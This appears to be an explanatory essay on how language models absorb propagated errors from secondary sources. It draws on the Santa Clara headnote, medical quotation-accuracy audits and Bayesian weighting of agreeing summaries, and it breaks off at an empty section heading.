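# Teaching language models to weigh unreliable secondary sources

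## Primary sources, secondary sources and how a model learns from them

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and along with grammar and style it learns a great deal about the world, such as what a court ruled, what a drug trial found or how a war began. Much of this information is second-hand. A judicial opinion may appear in the training text a handful of times, while hundreds of news stories, encyclopedia entries, lecture notes and blog posts describe it. Some of those descriptions are wrong, often in the same way, because their writers relied on one another instead of reading the opinion. Teaching a model to weigh unreliable secondary sources means teaching it to distinguish whether many people have checked a claim or only repeated it.

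A *primary source* is the original text or record that a claim is about. A *secondary source* reports, summarises or comments on a primary source. In law, the primary sources are mostly statutes, regulations and judicial opinions, while textbooks, law-review articles and publishers' summaries are secondary. In science, the primary source is the paper in which researchers first report a study, together with the data behind it, while review articles and press coverage are secondary. Historians use "primary" for documents from the time they study, such as letters, minutes and account books, and treat later historians' books as secondary.

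Lawyers also use the term *primary authority* for a text that has legal force, such as a constitution, statute, regulation or judicial opinion. A judge's private letter can be an excellent primary source about a case and still have no authority. Lawyers rank the authorities too, which gives law a more formal order of sources than medicine or history has.

Whether a text counts as primary depends on the claim. A review article is a secondary source on the twenty trials it covers and the primary source on what its authors concluded.

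### Primary and reliable

*Source reliability* is the probability that a claim of a given kind is correct when this source makes it. The same source can be reliable for one kind of claim and unreliable for another. The text of a statute settles how the statute reads, but not whether it is constitutional, how judges have interpreted it or whether anyone enforces it. The report of a trial with forty patients is the best evidence of what the researchers found in those patients, but rather weak evidence of whether the drug works. On that question, a careful review of thirty trials deserves more trust, even though it is a secondary source. A model that always preferred primary sources would do well on questions about what a document contains but badly on many questions about the world.

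In December 1882 Roscoe Conkling, a former senator representing a railroad, told the US Supreme Court that the drafters of the 1868 Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees every person "the equal protection of the laws", had meant to protect businesses as well as freed slaves. Conkling had sat on the drafting committee, so he was about as close to the events as a witness can be. According to Winkler (2018), in *The Untold Story of the Corporate Rights Movement*, his story was untrue, and no evidence shows that any of the drafters endorsed the idea. Early twentieth-century historians nonetheless built on Conkling's speech a theory that railroad lawyers in Congress had secretly written corporate protection into the amendment. Harkins (2014), in the *Saint Louis University Journal of Health Law & Policy*, recounts how widely readers accepted that theory and concludes that the evidence contradicts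 it.

### The Santa Clara headnote

The Court dismissed Conkling's case without deciding it. A companion case, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, reached the justices in January 1886 and led to one of the best-documented errors in American law.

California let most property owners, but not railroads, deduct their mortgages from the taxable value of their property. The Southern Pacific refused to pay and argued, among other things, that the rule denied it equal protection. On May 10, 1886, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the railroad, but on a much narrower ground. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the state board had included trackside fences in its valuation, which state law gave it no power to do. The Court could not separate the value of the fences from the rest, so the whole assessment failed. The Court therefore had, in Harlan's words, "no occasion to consider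 the grave questions of constitutional law".

The official report begins with a headnote, a short summary that a court's reporter or a publisher places above an opinion for the reader's convenience. The Supreme Court's reporter, J. C. Bancroft Davis, began his with "The defendant Corporations are persons within the intent of the clause", meaning the equal-protection clause. According to Davis, Chief Justice Morrison Waite said before the lawyers began that the Court did not wish to hear argument on whether the clause applied to these corporations, because all the justices thought that it did. Yet Davis also wrote that the Court had "passed by these questions" in its opinion, which gave careful readers grounds to doubt his first line. That sentence appears in the advocacy group Reclaim Democracy!'s transcription, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (2012).

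Sixteen days after the decision, Davis wrote to Waite to ask whether he had caught the remark correctly. Waite replied that the memorandum was accurate enough and let Davis decide whether to mention it, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question". Davis had not told Waite about any headnote. Harkins counts four justices who stated that the Court had left the question open: Waite in this reply, Harlan in the opinion, Stephen Field in a separate opinion complaining about the omission, and Joseph Bradley in an opinion for the Court in 1888. In his own headnote to that 1888 case, Davis describes the questions in *Santa Clara* as "argued (and not decided)".

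The witnesses were not consistent, however. Later in 1886, Harlan, who had written the opinion, said in a dissent that *Santa Clara* had decided the point, relying on the remark Davis had attributed to Waite. Bradley did much the same in a lower-court opinion in 1887. An author's later account of a primary source is therefore no substitute for reading the source.

Field did the most to spread the claim. Between 1886 and his retirement in 1897, the U.S. Supreme Court expressly addressed corporate personhood in eleven cases, and Field wrote the first seven opinions. None of those seven decisions depended on the point. He cited *Santa Clara* in four of them, and Harkins found that his page references lead to the headnote or to Waite's reported remark, never to the Court's opinion. Each new opinion also cited one or more of the earlier ones, so the support appeared to grow. The syllabus (the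 set of headnotes) to the Court's January 1889 decision in *Minneapolis & St. Louis Ry. Co. v. Beckwith* repeats that corporations are persons and lists *Santa Clara* as "followed", so one headnote had become the authority for another. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), Justice Powell's majority opinion cited the headnote and Justice Rehnquist's dissent cited the reporter's commentary, both to support the same claim.

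Modern descriptions vary. Winkler says outright that the headnote was wrong. The abstract of an article by Karlan at Stanford Law School says the Court "casually affirmed" the railroad's argument. That is defensible as a description of Waite's remark, but most readers would think it describes the ruling. An auditor would have to choose one of these readings before marking the sentence true or false.

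The Court eventually warned lawyers about headnotes. In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), the government's lawyers had relied on another of Davis's headnotes, to a 1900 case. The Court answered that a headnote is "not the work of the Court", though some states have a different rule by statute. It said that a headnote gives only the reporter's understanding of the decision, and that this one misinterpreted it. The Court now prints a similar notice with its syllabuses. The 1906 warning came two decades after *Santa Clara* and did not undo what Field and others had built.

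By then the proposition had become law. When a later court adopts a mistaken account of an earlier case in an opinion with legal force, it creates the rule that the earlier case lacked. The Supreme Court did not hold in 1886 that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, but this has been American law since Field's opinions at the latest, and the justices of 1886 probably believed it, if Waite's letter is any guide. A model that has learned to distrust the headnote could easily overcorrect and deny the last two points as well. It is also unclear how much the headnote mattered, since several of the scholars whom Harkins cites argue that lawyers of the period already took "persons" to include corporations, and that the courts would have reached the same rule without Davis's headnote. The rule had large effects. By 1912, on Winkler's figures, the Court had decided 312 Fourteenth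 Amendment cases on the rights of businesses and 28 on the rights of African Americans.

Copies of the primary source can also contain errors or differ from one another. The transcription on the Reclaim Democracy! site puts the value of the fences at $800 per mile, but the county's brief, as Harkins quotes it, has $300. The transcription contains other obvious scanning errors, so the 8 is probably a misread 3. The West Publishing version of the case omits the personhood headnote, and the Lawyers' Edition places a similar one last of four. A model may therefore learn different things from "the opinion" depending on which copy is in its training text.

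### From text to answer

Developers train a model in stages. In the first and longest, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text called the *pretraining corpus*. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by minimising the loss, which is the average of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it).

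It helps to work through a small invented case. Suppose the corpus contains 100 passages with the words "In *Santa Clara* the Supreme Court held that", of which 90 continue with corporations being persons and 10 with the fences. Suppose also that nothing earlier in the passages distinguishes the two groups. If the model gives probability p to the personhood continuation and 1 − p to the fences, its average loss at that point is

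−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 0.9, the share of passages that contain the error, and a loss of about 0.33 (with natural logarithms). A model that put 0.9 on the fences, the correct answer, would have a loss of about 2.08, more than six times as high, and further training would push it back toward the mistake. Harlan's opinion does not appear in the formula. If the corpus includes it, it counts as one more document whose tokens the model must predict.

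This conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing earlier distinguishes the passages, but in practice the model sees everything that precedes the sentence. If legal historians tend to write about fences and bloggers about persons, a model can lower its loss further by learning which kind of writer makes which claim. Next-token prediction can therefore teach a model a good deal about its sources, but it doesn't train the model to favor the historians' claim when a user asks a question in ordinary language with no other context. Such a question resembles the opening of a blog post at least as much as that of a monograph. Developers can make differences between sources easier to learn through *metadata conditioning*, which means putting a label, such as a web address or quality score, before each training document.

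The next stage, *fine-tuning*, trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with good answers. It turns a predictor of web text into a model that responds to requests, and it can instil habits such as citing sources or admitting doubt, but it cannot cover every misdescribed case. If the people who write the example answers rely on the common account themselves, fine-tuning will reinforce it.

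When a user asks the finished model about *Santa Clara* and supplies no documents, the model answers *closed-book*, from what is stored in its weights. It has no copy of the report and usually no record of where it learned a claim. With *retrieval*, software searches a collection of documents when the question is asked and adds what it finds to the model's input. This lets the model use the opinion itself, provided the search returns the right part. The Chan Robles site's copy of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific R. Co.* prints the personhood headnote at the top, under the heading "Syllabus". A system that fetched this page and kept only its opening lines would pass the headnote's error to the model under the name of the primary source.

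Retrieval also creates *knowledge conflicts*, which are disagreements between two documents or between a document and what the model learned in training. The model can follow either side, report the disagreement, or decline to answer because the evidence is insufficient (*abstention*). If the model states its confidence, researchers can test its *calibration*, which is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence.

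### Propagated and fabricated errors

A *propagated error* is a misstatement of a primary source that later texts copy from one another. A *fabricated error* is one that the model makes up, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. Readers can't tell the two apart from the output alone, and people tend to call both "hallucination", but they need different checks. Searching a case database exposes an invented case. It does not expose the *Santa Clara* error, because the case is real, the citation (118 U.S. 394) is correct, and Supreme Court justices have cited it for the proposition in question. Asking one model the same question ten times, or asking ten different models, may help detect fabrications, since they tend to vary between attempts, but it does little to detect an error that appeared in all the models' training data.

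Researchers with access to the corpus can use it to distinguish a propagated error from a fabrication. *Attribution* finds documents that state a claim, and *influence* finds documents that changed the model's output. An attribution search for the *Santa Clara* error would find many documents, and one for an invented case should find none. Some cases are mixed, such as when a model garbles a correct summary. A fabrication can also become a propagated error once people publish it and others copy it, as happened with Conkling's speech long before computers.

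### What a web corpus contains

There is no sound direct figure for how much of a pretraining corpus is secondary text. The nearest evidence concerns types of document. For *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained classifiers on a small set of hand-labelled web pages. They then applied the classifiers to more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering everything available up to August 2023. News articles, blogs, and the home pages of organisations, products and individuals together made up over 65 percent of the documents. Law, science and finance were among the least common subjects, so the researchers recommend adding collections of court opinions, academic papers and company filings.

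Web pages also make up most of the training data. The English part of the team's experimental corpus had about 1.2 trillion tokens, of which 889 billion came from web crawl and 33 billion, a little under 3 percent, came from scientific sources.

These numbers make it plausible that most rulings and studies reach a model through someone else's description, but they do not measure how often this happens. A company's home page is a primary source on what the company claims about itself. A news article may contain the only record of an interview, or rewrite a press release about a paper the journalist never read. A page that the classifier files under "law" could be a statute or a law firm's marketing. The 65 percent is also a share of documents rather than tokens, so a long judicial opinion counts the same as a three-line home page. It describes the raw crawl, which developers filter and reweight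 before training. Parmar and colleagues note that most makers of leading models do not disclose how they do this.

Later work has refined the categories, but they still don't separate primary from secondary sources. *Organize the Web* (2025) presents WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web text by topic and format, and a 200-billion-token corpus labelled this way. A format label could help separate news reports from academic writing, for example, but it applies to a whole document. "Secondary" describes the relation between one claim and one original, and a single document can contain both primary and secondary text, as the official report of *Santa Clara* does with Harlan's opinion and Davis's headnote.

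## Auditing how often secondary accounts misstate the original

The *Santa Clara* headnote shows how long a misstatement can last. To find out how common misstatements are, researchers have to compare a sample of secondary accounts with their originals. Medical researchers have done this since the 1980s in studies of *quotation accuracy*. In these studies, a "quotation" is any statement that an author backs with a reference, with or without quotation marks, and a *quotation error* is a statement that the reference does not support. The researchers count misspelled names and wrong page numbers separately, as less serious errors.

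### Running an audit

An auditor first decides which claims to study, such as every sentence about a Supreme Court opinion on a set of law-firm blogs, and randomly samples them. Picking suspicious claims would give a high error rate that didn't apply to the rest. For each sampled claim, the auditor copies the sentence with enough context to fix its meaning, finds the passage in the original that ought to support it, and grades the claim against that passage. The auditor uses the full text of the original because an abstract or headnote is already a summary and may contain the same error as the claim.

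Three grades are usually enough: supported, slightly wrong and seriously wrong. Medical auditors call the last two minor and major errors. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives an example of a minor error from an early audit, in which an author wrote of "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major error, the source doesn't support the claim at all. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) collects several examples. One article cited a paper as evidence that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the paper dealt only with treatment. Another article described its human subjects' blood levels as too low to be consistent with kidney failure, and cited a study of lead poisoning in which rats' kidneys stayed damaged after their blood lead had returned to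 normal.

The border between the grades is not always clear. For example, Mogull lists as minor a claim that researchers had found no link between retinol (vitamin A) in the blood and cancer, when they had studied only breast cancer. That error may matter little in the introduction to a paper on another subject, but a model trained on the claim could learn to give the same answer about other cancers, which the study does not support. An auditor should therefore define the grades to suit the intended use before reading any claims.

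Many medical auditors add a category for claims that cite a review article instead of the study it describes. Such a claim may be true, but a reader who follows the reference finds another summary rather than the evidence.

Two people should grade every claim independently and then discuss the ones on which they differ. They can measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

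κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose each grader marks 15 percent of claims as wrong. They would agree by chance on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 percent of claims. If they actually agree on 93 percent, κ is (0.93 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.73. Baethge and Jergas found the same average κ in the seven medical audits that reported it.

The last step is the interval. If 30 of 200 claims are wrong, the rate is 15 percent, but another random 200 would have given a somewhat different number. One standard formula for a 95 percent interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

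[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of claims and z is 1.96. With p = 0.15 and n = 200, the centre is 0.1566 and the half-width 0.0495, so the interval runs from about 10.7 to 20.6 percent. An audit of 800 claims with the same error rate would narrow it to between 12.7 and 17.6 percent.

The formula assumes that the claims are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 200 claims come from 20 blogs, ten from each, and some bloggers are more careless than others. To correct for this, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per blog and ρ is the correlation between claims on the same blog. With ρ at 0.1, the 200 claims give as much information as about 105 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 9.4 and 23.1 percent. Copying between blogs would widen it further.

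Medical articles come with reference lists, but much of the web does not, so someone auditing a pretraining corpus must first work out which original a sentence is about.

### One in four, or one in six

Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 audits covering 7,321 references and estimated a total error rate of 25.4 percent (interval 19.5 to 32.4), with major errors at 11.9 percent. Ten years later, they pooled 46 audits covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated a total error rate of 16.9 percent (14.1 to 20.0), with major errors at 8.0 percent.

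This apparent improvement comes from a change in how the rate is calculated. Most of the older audits divided the number of errors by the number of reference-list entries checked. Articles cite each entry 1.56 times on average, often for different claims, so there are more claims than entries. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the error rate per claim for the original 28 audits, they got 17.0 percent. They also found no trend in the error rate across quotations published between 1984 and 2022. Mogull had made the same correction in 2017 with a stricter selection of 15 audits, which changed the rate from 0.241 errors per reference to 14.5 percent per quotation. He excluded claims that merely cited a review.

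The correction relies on estimates in 22 of the 46 audits, where Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations from the number of references. Those audits have an average error rate of 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for the 24 that needed no estimate. One likely reason is that some auditors recorded at most one error per reference, however often the article cited it. The estimate then increases the number of quotations but not the number of errors, which makes the rate too low. Mogull points to a bias in the other direction, since four of his audits kept only the worst error for each reference. Baethge and Jergas think their figure is more likely too low than too high, and the gap between the two averages supports them.

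Neither average is a good guess for any particular body of text. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new audit could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent.

The older number is still in use. In 2026 researchers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published an audit in *The Lancet* of invented references. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, they wrote that "approximately one in four references in medical journal articles contains errors". That is a fair report of the 2015 review, and a careful grader would pass it, but the review's authors had revised the figure in 2025. An audit that compares claims only with the sources they cite will miss errors of this kind.

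### Severity, graders and fields

The threshold for an error matters as much as the denominator. For *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) emailed almost 128,000 authors in 2022, showed each a paragraph in which someone else had cited their work, and got 2,648 replies. Of the respondents, 8.1 percent said their article contradicted the statement or had nothing to do with it, 16.6 percent disagreed that the citation was appropriate, and 37.6 percent thought their article gave the statement less than full support. The survey can therefore yield an error rate of 8, 17 or 38 percent, depending on which answer counts as an error. Respondents were also fairly forgiving, since 43.7 percent of those who thought the citation oversimplified their work still called it appropriate.

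Only about 2 percent of the people Wakeling and colleagues emailed replied. The researchers attribute the low response to spam filters, which would do little harm to the results, but authors with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply.

Their own literature review contains a sentence that two competent graders could easily grade differently. It credits Mogull with noting that some studies count "the number of articles found to have at least one citation error". Mogull's distinction was between errors per quotation and errors per entry in the reference list. The sentence is roughly right if "articles" means the cited articles, but wrong if it means the citing articles, which is the more natural reading. Jergas and Baethge mention one audit that reported agreement separately for minor errors, with a kappa of only 0.26.

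Language models can do the grading much faster, but their mistakes then enter the result. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and two sizes of LLaMA 3.1 between November 2024 and January 2025, on citations that people had already graded. Gemini was the most accurate, at 69 percent. Only 55 of 220 known errors were caught when the whole cited article was supplied, compared with 113 using a three-step method that first picked out the article's five most relevant sentences. The researchers then applied the three-step method to 2,898 citations of the 100 most-cited open-access papers in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical articles. It flagged 981, or 34 percent.

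That isn't yet an estimate of how many were wrong. If t is the true error rate, s the share of errors that the method catches and f the share of correct citations that it flags by mistake, then

flagged share = s·t + f·(1 − t).

Here s is about 0.51, but the published abstract gives no value for f. If f were 0.2, the true rate would be about 44 percent, and if f were 0.3, it would be about 18 percent. The test set was also unreliable, since its human graders agreed with a kappa of only 0.31. All four models date from 2024, and models from late 2026 may grade far better. An auditor would still have to measure s and f for a new model before trusting its count.

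There is less evidence outside medicine. Price (2020), in *Journal Article*, reprints the abstract of a study in which Neal Smith and Aaron Cumberledge checked 250 random citations in high-impact general science journals and found errors in 25 percent. The formula above gives an interval of about 20 to 31 percent. Cumberledge later led a similar study of history journals. Wakeling and colleagues include it among 23 audits published since 2010, most of them medical, but don't report its error rate separately. Rates across the 23 audits ranged from 6.6 to 40 percent. In Wakeling and colleagues' own survey, rates ranged from 13.1 percent in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4 percent in engineering, and the differences were not statistically significant. They suggest that differences in method explain much of the variation between earlier studies. This is plausible, but only 156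 of their respondents were in the social sciences and humanities, too few to rule out a sizeable difference between fields.

Measured error rates depend on which journals are sampled, even within one specialty. Mogull compares two audits of orthopaedic journals that used similar methods at about the same time but found error rates of 34.2 and 17.9 percent. In the two journals that both audits sampled, the rates were close, at 22.8 and 20.0 percent in one and 15.8 and 16.2 percent in the other.

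### How a wrong claim spreads

Errors can concentrate on particular sources, and a model that learns the majority account of such a source may learn a false one. If the errors fell at random, an average of one in six would be a fairly mild problem, because most descriptions of any given study would be right. Wakeling and colleagues describe an extreme case from 2018, when Stang and colleagues examined how later papers had cited a commentary on the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a checklist for judging observational studies. The commentary argued against using the scale in systematic reviews, but 98 percent of the indirect quotations presented it as supporting that use.

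One explanation for misstatements is that authors copy citations without reading the originals. Jergas and Baethge report an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury (2005) that authors in physics copy about 70 to 90 percent of citations from other papers' reference lists without reading the papers cited. Simkin and Roychowdhury based the estimate on repeated misprints. If a hundred references to a paper contain misprints but only twenty of the misprints are different, most of the hundred authors probably copied the reference. Jergas and Baethge caution that an author may read a paper and still copy its reference from elsewhere. The estimate is therefore better evidence that people copy references than that they haven't read the papers.

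Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed a single claim through the literature. The claim is that beta-amyloid, a protein found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in, and injures, the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all 242 English-language papers indexed in PubMed that addressed the claim, and classified each of the 675 citations linking them as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked what he had extracted from 17 percent of the papers, including all those with original data.

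Four heavily cited papers with original data supported the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or refuted the claim. Three of these six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. Muscle biopsies typically contain thousands of fibres, but 28 of the patients had no affected fibres and the other seven had five or fewer. Of the 214 citations to the ten papers, 94 percent went to the four supportive ones. No one published a rebuttal of the critical data. Researchers generally didn't cite it, including the laboratory behind the supportive papers, which had produced some of it.

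Review articles multiplied the effect. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four studies, there are 14 citations and 54 paths, but only four studies. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations of the amyloid claim grew sevenfold to 636, and supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Four reviews by one research group were on 95 percent of all the paths, though they contained no data on the question.

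Some authors also misstated the papers they cited. One study found no precursor protein in three of five patients and found it in only a "few fibres" of the other two. Three later papers cited the study as confirming the claim, and those citations grew into 7,848 citation paths over the next ten years. In another case, the original authors wrote that the deposits "may represent early changes", but a later paper stated as fact that the deposits come first and cited them as support.

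Greenberg then ran a simulation in which every paper that made the supportive claim also cited the critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities in the network. The result shows how a literature can look settled while the data remain in dispute. It doesn't prove the claim false, and because Greenberg chose the claim for its importance, it can't show how many other beliefs grew this way.

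Ten days after Greenberg's paper appeared, The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, misdescribed its subject as a belief about skeletal muscle "in Alzheimer's patients". That is the wrong disease, which is a serious error under the rubric above. The mistake probably arose because Greenberg's abstract introduces beta-amyloid as a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease.

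### Summaries in law

In *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested whether free summaries influence lawyers and judges, even though both can consult the binding texts and have strong reasons to read them. Law students and faculty wrote Wikipedia articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions, which the researchers had paired by area of law, year and citation history. The researchers published one randomly chosen article from each pair between April 2019 and May 2020 and held back the other 77. They then counted how often Irish judges cited each decision up to the end of 2020.

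Across all courts, an article added about 0.12 citations a month, a rise of 23 percent that was only marginally significant (p = 0.074). The effect came from the High Court, which hears cases first and has the heaviest workload. There, an article added 0.129 citations a month to an average of 0.193, a highly significant rise of about 66 percent. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court showed no detectable change.

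The wording of judgments also moved slightly closer to that of the published articles, even when the researchers removed the articles' quotations from the decisions. Someone had evidently absorbed the articles' own account of the case, and not just used Wikipedia to find it. The researchers had no access to the lawyers' filings, so they could not tell whether that was mainly the judges, their staff or the lawyers. They suspect that judges' offices were at least partly responsible, because citations supporting a judge's conclusion rose but citations of cases that the judge distinguished did not.

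Most of the articles had been online for only about seven months when the count ended, and the pandemic had reduced the number of judgments. Still, the High Court result held when the researchers left out each pair of cases in turn. The experiment measured the articles' influence, not their accuracy, and the researchers didn't plant errors or check whether judges had repeated any. But it shows that text anyone can edit can influence a judgment, and a mistake that enters one may acquire legal force, as the one in *Santa Clara* did.

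Official summaries pose a different problem, because their authors often simplify on purpose. *Simplexity* (Blank and Osofsky, 2017) named this practice, in which a government explains the law in clear and simple terms without pointing out its complexity or changing the law to remove it. The paper's main example is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. According to an extract in the University of Miami's *Smart Takes* (2016), the IRS often "transforms complex, ambiguous law into seemingly simple statements" in its publications.

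Statutes, regulations and case law bind the IRS, but its publications, web pages and virtual assistants do not, as Blank and Osofsky explain in *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (2022). If a publication is more generous than the law, an IRS auditor can ignore it, and a taxpayer who relied on it has almost no protection against penalties. If it is less generous, people who read nothing else may pay more than they owe. A page on a government website is therefore good evidence of what the agency tells the public, but weaker evidence of what the law requires.

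Grading sentence by sentence works poorly on such texts because a sentence can summarize a rule fairly and still omit the one exception that decides a reader's case. It is better to make up cases, work out the answers from the statute, and compare them with the answers the guidance gives. Blank and Osofsky did something like this with the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool that asks users questions and then gives an answer. They tried common deductions, such as work clothes, medical expenses and gifts to charity. According to the tax blog Procedurally Taxing, the tool asked too few questions and left out some legal requirements, and some of its answers were inconsistent with the law. Their *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025) surveyed every US federal agency between 2019 and 2023 and found extensive use of automated guidance. These findings show how official summaries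 go wrong, but they don't give a rate to compare with medicine's one in six.

### When models write the secondary sources

Language models now produce some of the text that later models will learn from. Thompson and colleagues mention that vLex, a commercial legal database, has begun using them to summarize judgments. In medicine, the clearest sign of their use is fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues screened 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026), they found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 papers, and the rate had risen more than twelvefold since 2023, most sharply from mid-2024. The audit, as excerpted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, cites earlier studies in which 30 to 69 percent of model-generated biomedical references were fabricated. Those percentages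 describe earlier models and may not hold for the models of late 2026. The audit also mentions fraud and paper mills as sources of fake references, so models may not be responsible for all 4,046.

Invented references are still rare. About one in 24,000 of the 97.1 million references that Topaz and colleagues verified was fake, while roughly one quotation in six misstates a real source to some degree. A database search will expose a fake reference, as it will an invented court case, but it won't reveal that a real paper has been cited for something it doesn't contain.

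Baethge and Jergas write that AI may both cause quotation errors and help to detect them, and that a system that depends on the written record may repeat the record's mistakes. They consider the overall effect impossible to predict. The quotations in their review date from 2022 or earlier, and they suggest that their estimate may be among the last to be largely unaffected by AI.

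## Working out how much weight repeated agreement deserves

An audit measures how often one account is wrong, but a reader often has several accounts of the same ruling or study and must decide how much more confidence three deserve than one, or twenty than three. Probability theory gives a definite answer if the reader knows how reliable the accounts are and whether their writers worked independently. Researchers can judge a language model by comparing its confidence with that answer.

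### The weight of one source

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether the Supreme Court held in *Santa Clara* that the equal-protection clause covers corporations. Suppose a source gives the right answer with probability p, whichever answer that is. When the source's answer is "yes", a reader who follows Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on "yes" by

P(source answers "yes" | yes is right) / P(source answers "yes" | no is right) = p / (1 − p).

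With several sources, the reader multiplies by each ratio in turn, provided that the sources err independently. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each source has a weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which the reader adds to the case for the answer it gives. A source that is right half the time weighs nothing. One that is right less often has a negative weight, so its "yes" is evidence for "no". Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other way of combining the answers leads to fewer mistakes. The proof requires independent sources, known reliabilities and two answers that start out equally likely.

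Now suppose that someone who reads the primary text gets the answer right 98 percent of the time, and that a secondary summary is right 80 percent of the time. The weights are

- reading of the primary text: ln(0.98/0.02) = ln 49 = 3.89
- one summary: ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4 = 1.39
- three independent summaries: 3 × ln 4 = ln 64 = 4.16
- twenty copies of one summary: ln 4 = 1.39

If the reading gives "no" and three independent summaries give "yes", then "yes" is ahead by 0.27, which is odds of 64 to 49, or a probability of about 57 percent. If twenty copies of one summary give "yes", the odds favor the reading by 49 to 4, or about 12 to 1. The summaries can outweigh the reading in the first case because the reader of the primary text may also have made a mistake, such as taking a headnote for the opinion. The margin is small, though, and a reading that was right 99 percent of the time would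 weigh 4.60 and outweigh all three summaries.

Small errors in p therefore matter. The imaginary audit in the previous section, with 30 errors in 200 claims, put the error rate between 10.7 and 20.6 percent. A summary in that range weighs between 1.35 and 2.12, so two or three might be needed to outweigh the primary reading. The formula breaks down with very small samples. If an auditor checks ten claims and finds them all correct, the estimate of p is 1 and the weight is infinite. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a cautious substitute, p − ½, which stays finite but cannot take full advantage of one very good source. Under that rule the primary reading weighs 0.48 and two summaries together weigh 0.60, enough to overrule it.

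Many questions have more than two possible answers. For a question with n equally likely wrong answers, *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives a source that is right with probability p a weight of ln(np/(1 − p)). With ten wrong answers, a source that is right 80 percent of the time weighs 3.69, compared with 1.39 on a yes-or-no question, because two sources would seldom choose the same wrong answer by chance. Propagated errors make one wrong answer far more common than the others, which violates the assumption that all are equally likely, so the yes-or-no weight is safer for such errors.

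### When the summaries may be copies

Readers rarely know whether summaries are independent. Suppose there is an even chance that all n summaries copy one text and that all n writers worked independently, and that every summary makes the same claim. If the claim is true, the probability of this agreement is

½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8ⁿ,

because a single copied text is right with probability 0.8, while n independent writers are all right with probability 0.8ⁿ. If the claim is false, the probability is

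½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2ⁿ.

The halves cancel in the ratio, which gives the odds that the claim is true:

(0.8 + 0.8ⁿ) / (0.2 + 0.2ⁿ).

For three summaries this is

(0.8 + 0.512) / (0.2 + 0.008) = 1.312 / 0.208 = 6.3.

For twenty, 0.8²⁰ is 0.0115 and 0.2²⁰ is about 10⁻¹⁴, so the odds are

(0.8 + 0.0115) / (0.2 + 10⁻¹⁴) = 0.8115 / 0.2 = 4.1.

Twenty summaries that agree are weaker evidence than three that agree, because unanimity among so many suggests copying. If twenty independent writers were each right 80 percent of the time, they would all be right only about 1 percent of the time. The table also shows the probability of copying given that the summaries agree.

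| Summaries that agree | Odds if independent | Odds if copied | Odds with an even chance of each | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 64 | 4 | 6.3 | 66% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4 | 5.6 | 75% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 4 | 4.5 | 90% |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 4 | 4.1 | 99% |

In weights, three summaries are now worth 1.84 and twenty are worth 1.40. Neither comes near the 3.89 of the primary reading.

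The all-or-nothing assumption is crude. If nineteen summaries agreed and one differed, the twenty couldn't all be copies of one text, so the calculation would treat them all as independent and put the odds for the majority at 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion to one. But some of the nineteen would probably still be copies, so a usable method has to estimate copying for each pair of summaries.

### Followers and checkers

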